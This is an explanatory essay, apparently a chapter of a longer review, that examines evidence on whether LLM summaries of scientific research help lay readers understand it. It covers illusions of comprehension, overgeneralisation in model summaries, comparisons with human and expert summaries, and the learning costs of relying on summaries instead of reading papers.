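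The largest of the four studies used product information instead of research summaries. Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, had GPT-4o simplify manufacturers' descriptions of two pieces of treatment software, one for insomnia and one for nicotine dependence. In two experiments, a thousand Korean adults who slept badly or smoked read either the original or the simplified text. They rated their understanding from 0 to 4 before and after reading.

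| Topic | Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | Simplified | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Insomnia | Original | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Nicotine dependence | Simplified | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Nicotine dependence | Original | 1.32 | 1.35 |

The simplified texts raised perceived understanding by 0.28 and 0.22 points more than the originals did, which is less than half a standard deviation. Average ratings were still below the middle of the scale. Only the simplified versions had bold type and clear paragraph breaks, so the layout may explain part of the gain. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test knowledge and that people can feel confident about health information without understanding it.

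### Why ease can pass for understanding

People cannot directly measure how much of a text they have taken in. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) explains that the feeling of comprehension is often an inference, even though people seem to be observing their own knowledge directly. They base this inference partly on processing fluency, which is how easily they process the text.

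Summary A of the imaginary walking trial, with its familiar words and short sentences, shows how this could happen. The reader finds it easy to read, but has trouble telling whether that is because of the wording, what they already know about sleep, or a real grasp of the study. They take the ease as a sign that they have understood. Since nothing felt difficult, they have no reason to check, and they don't notice that the summary never mentions total sleep.

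*Overcoming Intuition* (Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2007) reports four experiments that made reasoning tasks feel harder, for instance by using a degraded font or having people furrow their brows. People who felt this difficulty relied less on mental shortcuts, and in one experiment they did better on logic problems. The researchers concluded that feeling difficulty makes people think more carefully. If so, people might read a summary less carefully than they should when it is very easy to read.

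*The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* disputes part of this account, arguing that the ease of reading a problem and the ease with which an answer comes to mind are separate and affect reasoning differently. A reader of summary A may therefore be confident that the walkers slept longer because that answer comes to mind quickly, however easy or hard the text was to read.

#### Missing a contradiction

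Readers can misjudge their understanding even when they are trying to find problems. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 psychology students short texts, some of which ended with two sentences that contradicted each other. One text said that polls showed Americans often changed which candidates they preferred, then explained "this stability" in their opinions. The students knew there might be contradictions and had to look for them. They also rated their understanding of each text from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an "illusion of knowing" when a student missed the contradiction but gave a rating of 3 or 4.

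The researchers varied the length of the text and the wording of its last sentence, which either referred back to something the reader should already know (as "this stability" does) or presented the same idea as a new conclusion. The table shows how often the illusion occurred.

| Length of text | Last sentence refers back | Last sentence presents a new conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 6% | 15% |
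| Three paragraphs | 23% | 51% |

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that when a sentence refers back to earlier text, readers look for a match there, but when information seems new, they add it without looking for one. Most of a research summary is new to lay readers, so they have little to check it against. An omission should also be harder to spot than a contradiction between neighbouring sentences.

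The ratings were weakly related to whether students found the contradiction. Based on the published counts, students who found it gave a rating of 3 or 4 in 80% of cases, and those who missed it did so in 68%. Someone who saw only the ratings would have struggled to tell the two groups apart.

#### Judging the subject instead of the text

Readers may also misjudge their understanding because they judge how familiar they are with a subject, rather than what they have learned from a particular text about it. Three experiments in *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension* (Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues, 1987) suggest this. Participants' judgements became more accurate after a practice test that let them see how they were doing.

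Glenberg and Epstein (1987), in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, had students with varying amounts of coursework in physics or music theory read 16 texts from both fields. The students were good at predicting which field they would do better in, but within a field, those with more expertise were worse at telling which texts they had understood.

This could explain the puzzling ratings in Guo and colleagues' experiment. People who already know something about diabetes may rate a diabetes summary highly and also answer more questions about it correctly, which would produce the weak positive relationship between ratings and scores. But they know the same amount about diabetes whether GPT-4 or a scientist wrote the summary, so ratings based on familiarity would be similar for both versions, even if one taught readers more.

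The psychologist John Dunlosky and others have studied how people use their sense of what they have learned to decide what to study again. A patient who wrongly believes they have understood a summary sees no reason to reread it or ask a doctor about it.

#### Knowing what something does

The illusion of explanatory depth is the mistaken belief that one could explain how something works. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments, by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. After learning to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower.

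People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that one reason may be that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Similarly, someone who learns from a medical summary that a drug lowers blood pressure could mistakenly feel that they know how it does so.

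This illusion probably has little to do with the scores in the experiments on LLM summaries, because most of their questions concern stated facts, where people overestimate themselves less. It matters more for readers who expect to explain a finding to someone else or apply it to their own case. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to answers from AI could make it worse, because people may feel that they know whatever they can quickly look up. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how much readers of summaries think they know.

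### Surer of their own judgement

Simple science writing can also make people more willing to decide for themselves whether a claim is true, which psychologists call the easiness effect. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave lay readers scientific arguments that varied in how easy they seemed to understand. The easier arguments were more persuasive, and they left readers more confident in their own evaluation and less inclined to consult an expert.

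*When science becomes too easy*, by Lisa Scharrer and others, then tested published articles. According to Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, 73 Germans imagined that a friend had asked them about a health claim, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They then read about relevant research in either a popular press article or a digest for experts. They found both kinds of text credible, but after the popular articles they agreed more with the claim, felt surer that they understood the issue and were less likely to say they needed an expert.

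Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* objects that 73 people is a small sample. The popular articles were also not only easier, but left out technical detail that might have made readers more cautious. But similar effects have appeared with other materials. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), 179 people watched animated summaries of studies. Those who saw plain language versions found the studies more credible and were more confident that they could evaluate them. Showing people a video beforehand that was meant to counteract this bias made no difference.

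Scharrer et al. (2021) found that easy text made people rely more on their own judgement only when the claim agreed with what they already believed. The evidence on whether easier text seems more credible is mixed. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* discusses experiments in which references and details about methods made a text more credible, and in an online experiment, 1,467 lay readers found easier research summaries no more trustworthy than harder ones.

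A plain language summary written by a person should have the same effect if it is equally easy to read, because nothing in these experiments is specific to LLMs. Google's simplified passages raised both readers' confidence and their number of correct answers, so some of the added confidence was justified.

### When ease is a good guide

A text full of unfamiliar terms feels difficult, and people who don't know the terms do understand less of it, so in many everyday cases readers are right to treat ease as a sign of understanding. In *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth*, 166 people read plain language summaries and scientific abstracts from a psychology journal. They found the summaries easier to understand and understood their content more accurately. They were also more confident about making a decision based on the summaries, as the easiness effect predicts.

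This result probably differs from Guo and colleagues' because the readers were comparing different things. Abstracts and plain language summaries differ greatly in vocabulary, which affects both how easy a text feels and what a lay reader can learn from it. Two plain language summaries of the same abstract may differ mainly in which facts and explanations they include, and readers can't notice that a fact is missing if they have never heard of it. How easy a summary feels is therefore a better guide to whether readers have followed it than to whether it contains what they need.

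By this reasoning, some of the four opinion studies are weaker than others. The higher ratings for simplified product information and computer science summaries may well reflect some real improvement, because readers were comparing an easier text with a more technical one. The ratings in Ágústsdóttir and colleagues' trial are weaker evidence about comprehension, because both texts were already meant for lay readers.

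Serra, in *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, accepts that ease of reading can mislead people in the laboratory but doubts that this matters much in everyday learning. Psychologists often vary how easy a text is to read by changing the font or print quality, which gives readers no information about the content. A student in a course has better evidence of how well they understand, such as homework marks and questions they couldn't answer. This objection is weaker for research summaries, because most people read a summary only once and nobody tests them on it.

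If difficulty made people think harder, they should learn more from text that is slightly harder to read. Some early experiments with awkward fonts seemed to show this benefit, but attempts to repeat it have largely failed, which casts doubt on the idea. The failures don't show that people judge their own understanding well, because an easy text can make readers overconfident even if a hard-to-read font doesn't help them learn.

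### How much of the gap this explains

Readers' poor judgment of their own understanding can explain why those given GPT-4's summaries gave them ratings similar to those of the human versions despite answering fewer questions correctly, but it can't explain their lower scores.

It is also unclear whether fluency affected the ratings. Guo and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's smooth prose concealed how little its readers had learned. If so, ease of reading would have raised the ratings by about as much as weaker comprehension lowered them. The ratings may instead have been too insensitive to register a modest difference in comprehension. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require two effects to cancel out, and it fits both the small coefficients in Guo and colleagues' data and the near-zero correlations in ReLay. Insensitive ratings probably account for most of the mismatch. Fluency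 may add to it, especially since developers train LLMs on people's preferences, but nobody has measured how much.

Experimenters could distinguish these two explanations by writing four versions of each summary, smooth or slightly clumsy and with or without an important finding. If fluency misleads readers, they should rate their understanding higher after reading the smooth versions, even when the clumsy ones contain the same information and lead to the same test scores. If ratings are merely insensitive to how much readers understand, omitting the finding should lower test scores but barely change the ratings, whether the summary is smooth or clumsy.

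Researchers should also ask how likely readers think it is that each answer is correct, because a clarity score from 1 to 5 can't be compared directly with a test result. With confidence measured as a percentage,

overconfidence = average confidence − percentage of answers correct

In the imaginary walking trial, 35% of summary A's readers and 85% of summary B's correctly answered the question about total sleep. If both groups were 80% sure of their answers on average, A's readers would be overconfident by 45 percentage points, which is a serious problem, while B's would be underconfident by only five.

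## Whether understanding the summary means understanding the paper

Readers can be right about everything in a summary, and rightly confident, yet still be wrong about the research. Imagine an experiment in which researchers teach forty male mice to press a lever for alcohol, then take the lever away for two weeks. Half of the mice get a new drug before the lever returns, and they press it half as often as the others. Brain recordings show less activity in a region that responds to cues for alcohol. According to the paper's abstract, the drug "reduced relapse in male mice". A chatbot writes:

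> A new drug reduces relapse into drinking by half. It works by calming a part of the brain that responds to reminders of alcohol.

A woman whose brother has stopped drinking reads this summary. On a test, she correctly answers questions about what the drug does, how large its effect is and how it works. She also concludes that the drug would halve her brother's risk of drinking again. The experiment gives her very little reason to think so, because the researchers tested the drug only on male mice, and "relapse" meant pressing a lever. But she hasn't misread the summary. People normally use "relapse" to describe a person who starts drinking again, and nothing in the summary suggests that the subjects were mice.

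Harder questions wouldn't expose the mistake if the examiner wrote them from the summary, a problem that also makes some of the earlier experiments hard to interpret. If the examiner asked whether the drug might help a man who has given up alcohol, the reader would say yes and be marked correct. Clear writing makes the problem worse because more readers absorb the mistake. If 90 out of 100 readers understand the chatbot's summary, about 90 come away with a false belief, while a muddled version that only 50 could follow would mislead fewer.

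### How often models broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often LLMs overgeneralise. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 based on 200 abstracts and 600 on 100 full medical articles. Half of the abstracts came from four leading medical journals, and half from *Nature*, *Science* and two other journals that the researchers class as multidisciplinary. Two coders looked for three kinds of broad claim in each text's statements about results.

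| Kind of claim | Original abstract | LLM summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic: applies to a whole category, with no "many" or "75%" | Disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs" | It "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" |
| Present tense | Coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
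| Action-guiding: recommends something | Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" | The diet "should be considered" |

A text counted as generalised if it contained at least one such claim. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and largely agreed with the other two (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). The coders compared each summary with the original text and faulted it only if it went further than the original. They didn't judge whether the evidence justified a broad claim.

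The next table gives the share of generalised texts for the 100 medical abstracts, which all ten models summarised. The last column is for a prompt that told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, which the researchers tried on only some of them.

| Writer | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| The papers' authors (original abstracts) | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
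| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made generalised claims more likely from every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the abstracts, it multiplied the odds of such a claim by 1.9. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who are told not to think of something and then can't stop, though they say the idea is untested. A simpler explanation may be that models write more when told to be accurate, which gives them more chances to include a broad claim. The statistical analysis doesn't adjust for the length of the summaries.

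Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. That is fair for Claude 2, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the share of generalised texts (p = 0.064). It did about as well as ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047), which they list among the models that overgeneralise. Neither result meets the threshold of 0.025 that they set to correct for multiple tests.

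The temperature setting, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, mattered more than the wording of the request. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised claim were 76% lower than at 0.7. Most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change this setting.

### Tense and missing mice

For the four older models at least, these rates in effect measure only how often summaries changed the past tense to the present. Peters and Chin-Yee counted those changes separately, and in every condition that count equals their main measure, the number of summaries that generalised when their source had not (41 and 41 for GPT-4 Turbo with the simple request, for example).

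Some of those changes are harmless. Few people will be misled if a summary has coffee "does not" cause early heartbeats where the paper has "did not." Other changes remove almost all the limits on a finding. One abstract reported a trial of the drug dulaglutide, taken once a week at one of two doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were taking other treatments. Over 26 weeks, the drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A doctor could act on that sentence without knowing that the trial lasted only half a year.

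The coding can also miss serious errors. "The drug reduced relapse" and "the drug reduces relapse" both omit the male mice, but the first isn't a generalisation by the published definitions because it is in the past tense. The researchers suggest, among other things, that developers make their systems report results in the past tense automatically. This would improve the scores, but the summary would still not mention the mice.

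No readers took part in the study, so it can't show how many people would draw a false conclusion from these summaries. The models are also old, with the newest dating from early 2025. ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did worse than their predecessors, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo.

### Scientists and press officers exaggerate too

People also overstate research, and the abstracts support this. Of the 200 originals, 108 already contained a generalised claim. Only 20 of those were medical, so 88 of the 100 abstracts from the multidisciplinary journals must have had one. An LLM could hardly make these broader. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries added 33 generalised texts, 30 of them medical. Part of the difference between the medical and multidisciplinary texts is probably convention, because leading medical journals tend to prefer the past tense.

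Peters and Chin-Yee also cite earlier research that found exaggeration by scientists and reporters, including in press releases about health. The publicity for their own study is an example. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that chatbots were nearly five times as likely as people to produce broad generalisations, and the paper's abstract makes the same claim. But the figure behind it, 4.85, is an odds ratio, which is close to the ratio of probabilities only when broad claims are rare. If 30% of the human summaries contained a broad claim, the odds would be 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives 2.08, which corresponds to a probability of 68%, so the LLM summaries would be a little over twice as likely to contain one.

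Spitale and Germani (2026) repeat the "nearly five times" figure in their eLife article, *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*. They also describe a case from 2009, before LLMs, in which scientists citing one another had gradually come to present hypotheses as facts. The resulting distortions appeared in eight of nine funded grant applications.

Human summaries also leave out a lot, as those by PLOS authors and by August and colleagues' science writer did, so an LLM summary isn't necessarily worse than what people would otherwise read. But good human writers can avoid overgeneralising. The 4.85 comes from a comparison with *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new studies for other doctors. Their summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalised claim, while the odds of an LLM summary containing one were nearly seven times those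 of the articles. These experts are a demanding standard, though, and a university press office, which has reasons to make a finding sound important, might do no better than the models.

### Newer models against human writers

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five much newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raters recruited online compared a human summary with one from each model, without knowing which was which. They ranked the human summary higher 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. When the researchers had people write new summaries that couldn't have been in any model's training data, the human lead in content grew.

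This is close to what Guo and colleagues suspected of GPT-4, that its prose was smooth but carried less information. It doesn't retest Peters and Chin-Yee's finding, though, because nobody coded the summaries for overgeneralisation. Many of the documents also weren't research papers. Only one of the five collections, SciNews, is mainly about explaining science to outsiders, and the others include very long texts and European legal documents in 24 languages.

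The SciNews results show why faithfulness is difficult to score. Liu and colleagues used automatic methods that, like ReLay's, check a summary claim by claim. When only the source paper counted as evidence, the human texts scored below the average of the five models. When outside knowledge also counted, they scored above it. The human writers had evidently added true background that wasn't in the paper, and Guo and colleagues think lay readers need such background. Models add background too, but checkers often can't find support for it, as ReLay's factuality scores showed.

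### Who notices an omission

Specialists can spot what a text leaves out. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten headache doctors each used the research literature to answer a different clinical question in 200 to 300 words. A system that searched PubMed and read the abstracts answered the same questions, once with each of three models. Each doctor then judged all four answers to five of the other doctors' questions, taking off a point for every flaw.

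| Average score out of 10 | Specialists | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

Sonnet equalled the specialists on correctness and conciseness but trailed them on completeness and usefulness. None of the differences was significant, but the gap in usefulness came close (p = 0.057), and with fifty judgements per writer the study could easily have missed a real difference. The doctors preferred the specialist's answer in 26 of 50 cases. The specialists lost the fewest points for missing concepts and key references, and the doctors' comments praised details such as drug doses. Sonnet lost the fewest points for invented content.

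These texts combine many papers, so the scores don't carry over directly to a summary of a single paper. The study is more useful for showing who can detect an omission. A doctor with twenty years' experience notices when an answer leaves out an important trial, while a patient would find the same answer complete.

An experiment on memory gives some reason to doubt that having already read a paper protects someone from a bad summary of it. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Kohno and colleagues, 2026), people watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read an accurate or misleading AI summary of it. The summary came one to two days after the video, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). People who read an accurate summary then remembered key details correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read a misleading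 one. Knowing that an AI had written the summary made no difference. However, the experiment used an animated video rather than a research paper, which a reader can reopen to check.

### How short a summary can be

The shortest summaries omit nearly everything in a paper. *Not too long do read* compares how five downloadable models and human researchers summarize biomedical papers in one line. The human summaries are notes that researchers had written on the references in their review articles, and they average 25 words. The models received five examples and a target length for each summary, but most models exceeded the target, and Qwen3 averaged 153 words.

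The abstracts have an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of 16.2. The human notes are slightly easier to read, at 15.3, while the models' summaries range from 18.1 for Llama 4 to 23.8 for gpt-oss. Sentences average 38 words in the gpt-oss summaries and 22 in the human notes, which by the formula accounts for about six of the 8.5 grades between them. About 54% of the words in the human notes appear in the abstract, compared with 60% to 67% for the models. The study didn't test any readers.

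The human notes aren't necessarily more accurate. One describes a paper that narrowed down the position of a gene variant affecting milk production in dairy cattle. The note is about mapping such genes "in farm animals" and doesn't mention milk, cattle or where the variant is. A geneticist looking for a method would find that enough, but a dairy farmer would learn almost nothing.

Spitale and Germani argue that a summary's ideal length depends on what the reader wants to do with it. They express the value V of a summary of length L as

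V(L) = R(L) × U(L) / C(L)

R is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, C is how much attention reading requires, and U is whether the text is usable. U stays near 1 while the summary includes the conditions under which its claims hold, then drops sharply when the summary is too short to include them.

Suppose the mouse experiment has three summaries, and C is the number of words divided by 100. A reader can reconstruct 60% of what matters from a 60-word version, 40% from a 20-word version that still mentions male mice, and 15% from "A new drug reduces relapse". If all three are usable, their values are 1, 2 and 3, so the five-word version is best for a scientist deciding which papers on addiction to read. That version is useless to a doctor advising a patient, so its U is about 0 and the 20-word version is best. The formula is a way of thinking about the problem, and Spitale and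 Germani don't fit it to any data. They expect most harm to come from summaries made for one purpose and reused for another, such as a note written while sorting papers that someone later pastes into a treatment guideline. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tracked a machine-written summary through this kind of reuse.

Their proposal is that AI tools should report how much a summary removes and how easily a reader can get it back. They suggest three measures:

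- **Coverage** is the share of the summary's claims that have a link to a source.
- **Depth** is how much work it takes to get from a claim to the passage behind it. A link to a forty-page report scores badly.
- **Warrant** is whether that passage supports the claim.

Warrant seems the hardest to achieve. Spitale and Germani cite a test of 14 models working as research agents, in which over 94% of the links worked but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences that cited them. A strict check of warrant would also catch the chatbot's mistake about relapse, because the passage used to support the claim would be about male mice.

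None of the three measures how much a summary leaves out. If the drug had caused seizures in four of the twenty treated mice and the summary omitted this, every remaining claim could still link to a passage that supported it, and the summary would get a perfect score. To report omissions, a tool would need a list of the paper's main points to compare with the summary. People would first have to agree on that list, and ReLay's annotators found it hard to agree on the main points of even an abstract.

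## Whether summaries replace reading the paper, and what is lost

Even a summary that is accurate and omits nothing important may leave its reader with less understanding than the paper would, if people come to understand a difficult text by working through it. The Transmitter's *‘Friction-maxxing’ in school*, a 2026 essay by a lecturer at the University of Pennsylvania, makes this argument about neuroscience students. Friction-maxxing means deliberately choosing inconvenience, such as going to the shop instead of ordering a delivery, to build up tolerance for it. The lecturer wants students to do the same with research papers by reading and summarising them without LLMs.

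Unfamiliar jargon shows readers how little they know. A student in the lecturer's seminar began a project feeling well informed and lost that confidence after one or two papers. He might have kept it if an LLM had translated the papers. The lecturer also points out that neuroscientists need papers from many fields. Someone who studies schizophrenia, for example, may have to read neurochemistry and sociology. It takes practice to get what you need from such a paper without knowing every term. Students also need this practice before they can check what an LLM tells them about a paper.

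Most of these benefits come from learning to read papers in general, so they matter to a future scientist but hardly at all to a patient who will only ever look at one study of their own illness. The evidence is one teacher's experience, with no comparison class that used LLM summaries. The lecturer's students also get help from secondhand explanations of research, including textbooks, popular science articles and the expert commentaries that journals publish on new papers. The objection applies to reading a summary instead of the paper, and only weakly to reading one alongside it.

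### Web links against a chatbot's answer

Marketing professors Melumad and Yun (2025) ran the largest test of the effort argument, reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. It comprised seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people learned about a practical topic from either an LLM or ordinary Google results, then wrote advice on it for a friend. Hedrih (2026) describes the first experiment in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In it, 1,104 people used Google or ChatGPT for as long as they liked to find out how to plant a vegetable garden.

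People who used LLMs spent less time learning and said they had learned less. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like everyone else's. In another experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. The raters found the LLM users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to the press release that Price (2025) reprints in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*.

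Melumad and Yun tested whether the differences arose because ChatGPT gave people less information. They gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a single ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some saw ordinary links and others saw AI Overview, the summary that Google generates for a search. The differences remained in both experiments. The experiment with identical facts is the best evidence that a summary can reduce what people learn even when it omits nothing.

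None of these measures tested knowledge, though. Melumad and Yun inferred depth from what people said they had learned and from the advice they wrote, which human judges and text-analysis software assessed. People may have written short advice because they cared less, rather than because they knew less, and Hedrih notes that participants were paid the same however good their advice was. The people with the easier task also thought they had learned less, even though easy text often makes people overconfident. They may have noticed how little time they had spent.

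The samples were also large enough to make small differences significant. With 1,104 people in two equal groups, the smallest difference that reaches significance is about

1.96 × 2 / √1104 = 0.12 standard deviations

The same result in experiment after experiment is good evidence that the effect exists, but it doesn't make the effect large.

Melumad and Yun also ran an experiment, with about 800 people, using a version of ChatGPT that gave web links beside its answers. Only about one in four people clicked on any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. The ChatGPT users still had shallower knowledge than people who used Google. Melumad writes in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that once people had a summary, "they weren't motivated to dig deeper into the original sources". If a publisher puts a link to the paper under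 its summary, most readers will probably ignore it.

These results apply only partly to research papers. Someone who searches the web for gardening advice compares several readable pages and works out how they fit together, whereas a paper is a single source whose material is already organised. A paper may also be too technical for an outsider to read. Effort helps when it goes into connecting ideas, and a lay reader who is stuck on a term like "lung parenchyma" is not doing that. The experiments are therefore more relevant to a scientist who asks a chatbot for an overview of twenty papers than to a patient who reads a summary of one.

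### Notes, a chatbot or both

Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory*, did test knowledge, three days after the study session. They recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven English schools. Each pupil studied two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis. For one passage, every pupil used a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and could define words, explain concepts or summarise key points. For the other, some pupils only took notes and the rest took notes and used the chatbot. Pupils spent 10 to 15 minutes on each passage and didn't know they would be tested.

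The test separately measured two levels of understanding that most experiments on research summaries combine. Pupils could earn up to 20 points per passage for facts stated in the text, and up to 12 more for connecting distant parts of the passage or inferring something it only implied. In a third task, they wrote down everything they remembered, for up to 50 points. The raters who scored the written answers didn't know how each pupil had studied.

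Pupils did significantly better on both stated facts and inference after taking notes than after using the chatbot alone. They also did better when they combined the chatbot with notes. Yet most preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it had helped them more, so this is another case in which the less effective method was rated higher.

Pupils who used the chatbot scored higher when they also took notes, so the problem with using the chatbot alone may be what pupils don't do while they use it. Kreijkes and colleagues had no group that only read the passage, partly because they assumed that almost any activity would beat passive reading. Compared with reading alone, the chatbot may therefore have helped (though less than notes did), made no difference, or done harm.

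The pupils also read the original passage in every condition, so the experiment is a better guide to asking a chatbot about a paper while reading it than to reading a summary instead. The researchers had also adapted the passages for this age group, so the chatbot had less to explain than it would with a research paper. Students can still follow one easy practical lesson, which is to write something down in their own words, whether they read the paper, a summary or both.

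### When the short version teaches more

Older evidence, by contrast, favors summaries. In *A comparison of texts and their summaries*, Reder and Anderson (1980) prepared summaries of the main points of college textbook chapters in a range of fields. In a series of studies, some people studied a chapter and others studied its summary. Those who studied summaries remembered the main points better after 20 minutes, after a week and even after 6 to 12 months. This suggests that the extra effort of studying a longer text does not always produce more durable knowledge.

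The most likely explanation is that summary readers spend more time on the main points. Suppose two students each have half an hour. One reads a 6,000-word chapter in which the main points take up 1,200 words, and the other studies a 1,200-word summary of those points. If they spread their time evenly, the first student spends six minutes on the main points and the second spends thirty. The second student can go over each point several times and has no examples or side issues to confuse with the main points.

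This advantage disappears if the second student stops after six minutes. Melumad and Yun's participants could stop whenever they liked, and those who used LLMs spent less time learning. People usually choose a summary to save time, so few will study it for as long as they would have studied the paper. The benefit Reder and Anderson found is therefore most relevant to students preparing for an exam.

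A summary can also safely drop more from a textbook chapter than from a paper. Much of a chapter is examples and elaboration, and a student who forgets them may still know the principle. In a paper, a detail can determine what the finding means, as the male mice did in the relapse experiment. A test that covers only the main points can't show that readers could do without such details.

A more recent comparison doesn't clearly favour effort either. *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024) compared people who learned from a book, the web or a GPT chatbot and then drew concept maps, which are diagrams of how ideas connect. The chatbot users identified and connected the basic concepts about as well as the others. The book group struggled at first, but the researchers found no remarkable differences between the groups when they looked at the retention test module by module. They suggest that the book readers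 retained more of what they had learned. That may be right, but these results are a weak argument for reading the book.

### Readers who would never open the paper

Comparing a summary with the full paper may be beside the point if the reader was never going to open the paper. For most members of the public, the alternative to a summary is at best the abstract and more often nothing. Let N be the percentage of questions about a study that people can answer without reading anything, S the percentage after a summary and P the percentage after the paper. Suppose a share q of people would have read the paper if there were no summary, and a share r of those now stop at the summary. The average change in what people know is then

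change = (1 − q) × (S − N) − q × r × (P − S)

Summaries help people who would have read nothing, but they can reduce understanding among people who would have read the paper. Suppose average comprehension is 25% for people who read nothing, 55% for those who read only the summary and 75% for those who read the paper. If only 1% of a newspaper's readers would have opened the paper, giving everyone a summary raises the average by more than 29 percentage points, even if that 1% now read only the summary. In a seminar where 90% of students would have read the paper and half of those now read only the summary, the average falls by six points. These numbers are invented, but they show why a science journalist and a university lecturer can reach opposite conclusions about the same summary.

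Lay readers may not understand any less by reading a summary instead of the paper. In Google's experiment, people understood simplified biomedical passages better than the originals, so readers without training could understand a summary better than the paper. A summary can also lead people to the paper. In August and colleagues' research, newcomers asked for the article more often after reading a plainer summary.

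A summary is better than nothing only if it doesn't mislead. A reader who is wrongly told that a new drug halves relapse would have been better off without the summary, because she would have had no opinion about the drug instead of a false one.

### Screening papers, learning a field and acting on a result

A scientist screening papers to decide which to open loses little by reading a summary first. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) watched 30 social scientists and social science students use a specialised search engine. Each did one ten-minute search with the ordinary list of results and another with an AI summary of the top five results shown above the list. GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries from titles, abstracts and keywords, and gave each source a clickable number.

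| Average per search | Without summary | With summary |
|---|---|---|
| Results opened | 4.67 | 3.83 |
| Results bookmarked | 5.87 | 5.00 |
| Searches reworded | 4.73 | 4.27 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study had only 30 participants, and their behaviour varied so much that it could easily have missed a real fall of a third in the number of results opened. Participants rarely expanded the summary beyond its first four lines. Fifteen preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the one without, and seven had no preference. Some used the summary to check that they had chosen the right keywords. One called it a good starting point but said that "it didn't decrease my job at all".

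The task was to bookmark sources, so nobody could finish it by reading the summary alone. People who only want an answer may behave differently, though the evidence on whether summaries stop people from looking further is mixed. Schott and colleagues cite research on general web search in which chatbot users visited far fewer original sources, and an eye-tracking study in which Google's AI Overviews had no effect on clicks. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) links LLM use in everyday browsing to more individual exploration and to a shift in which parts of the web people pay attention to.

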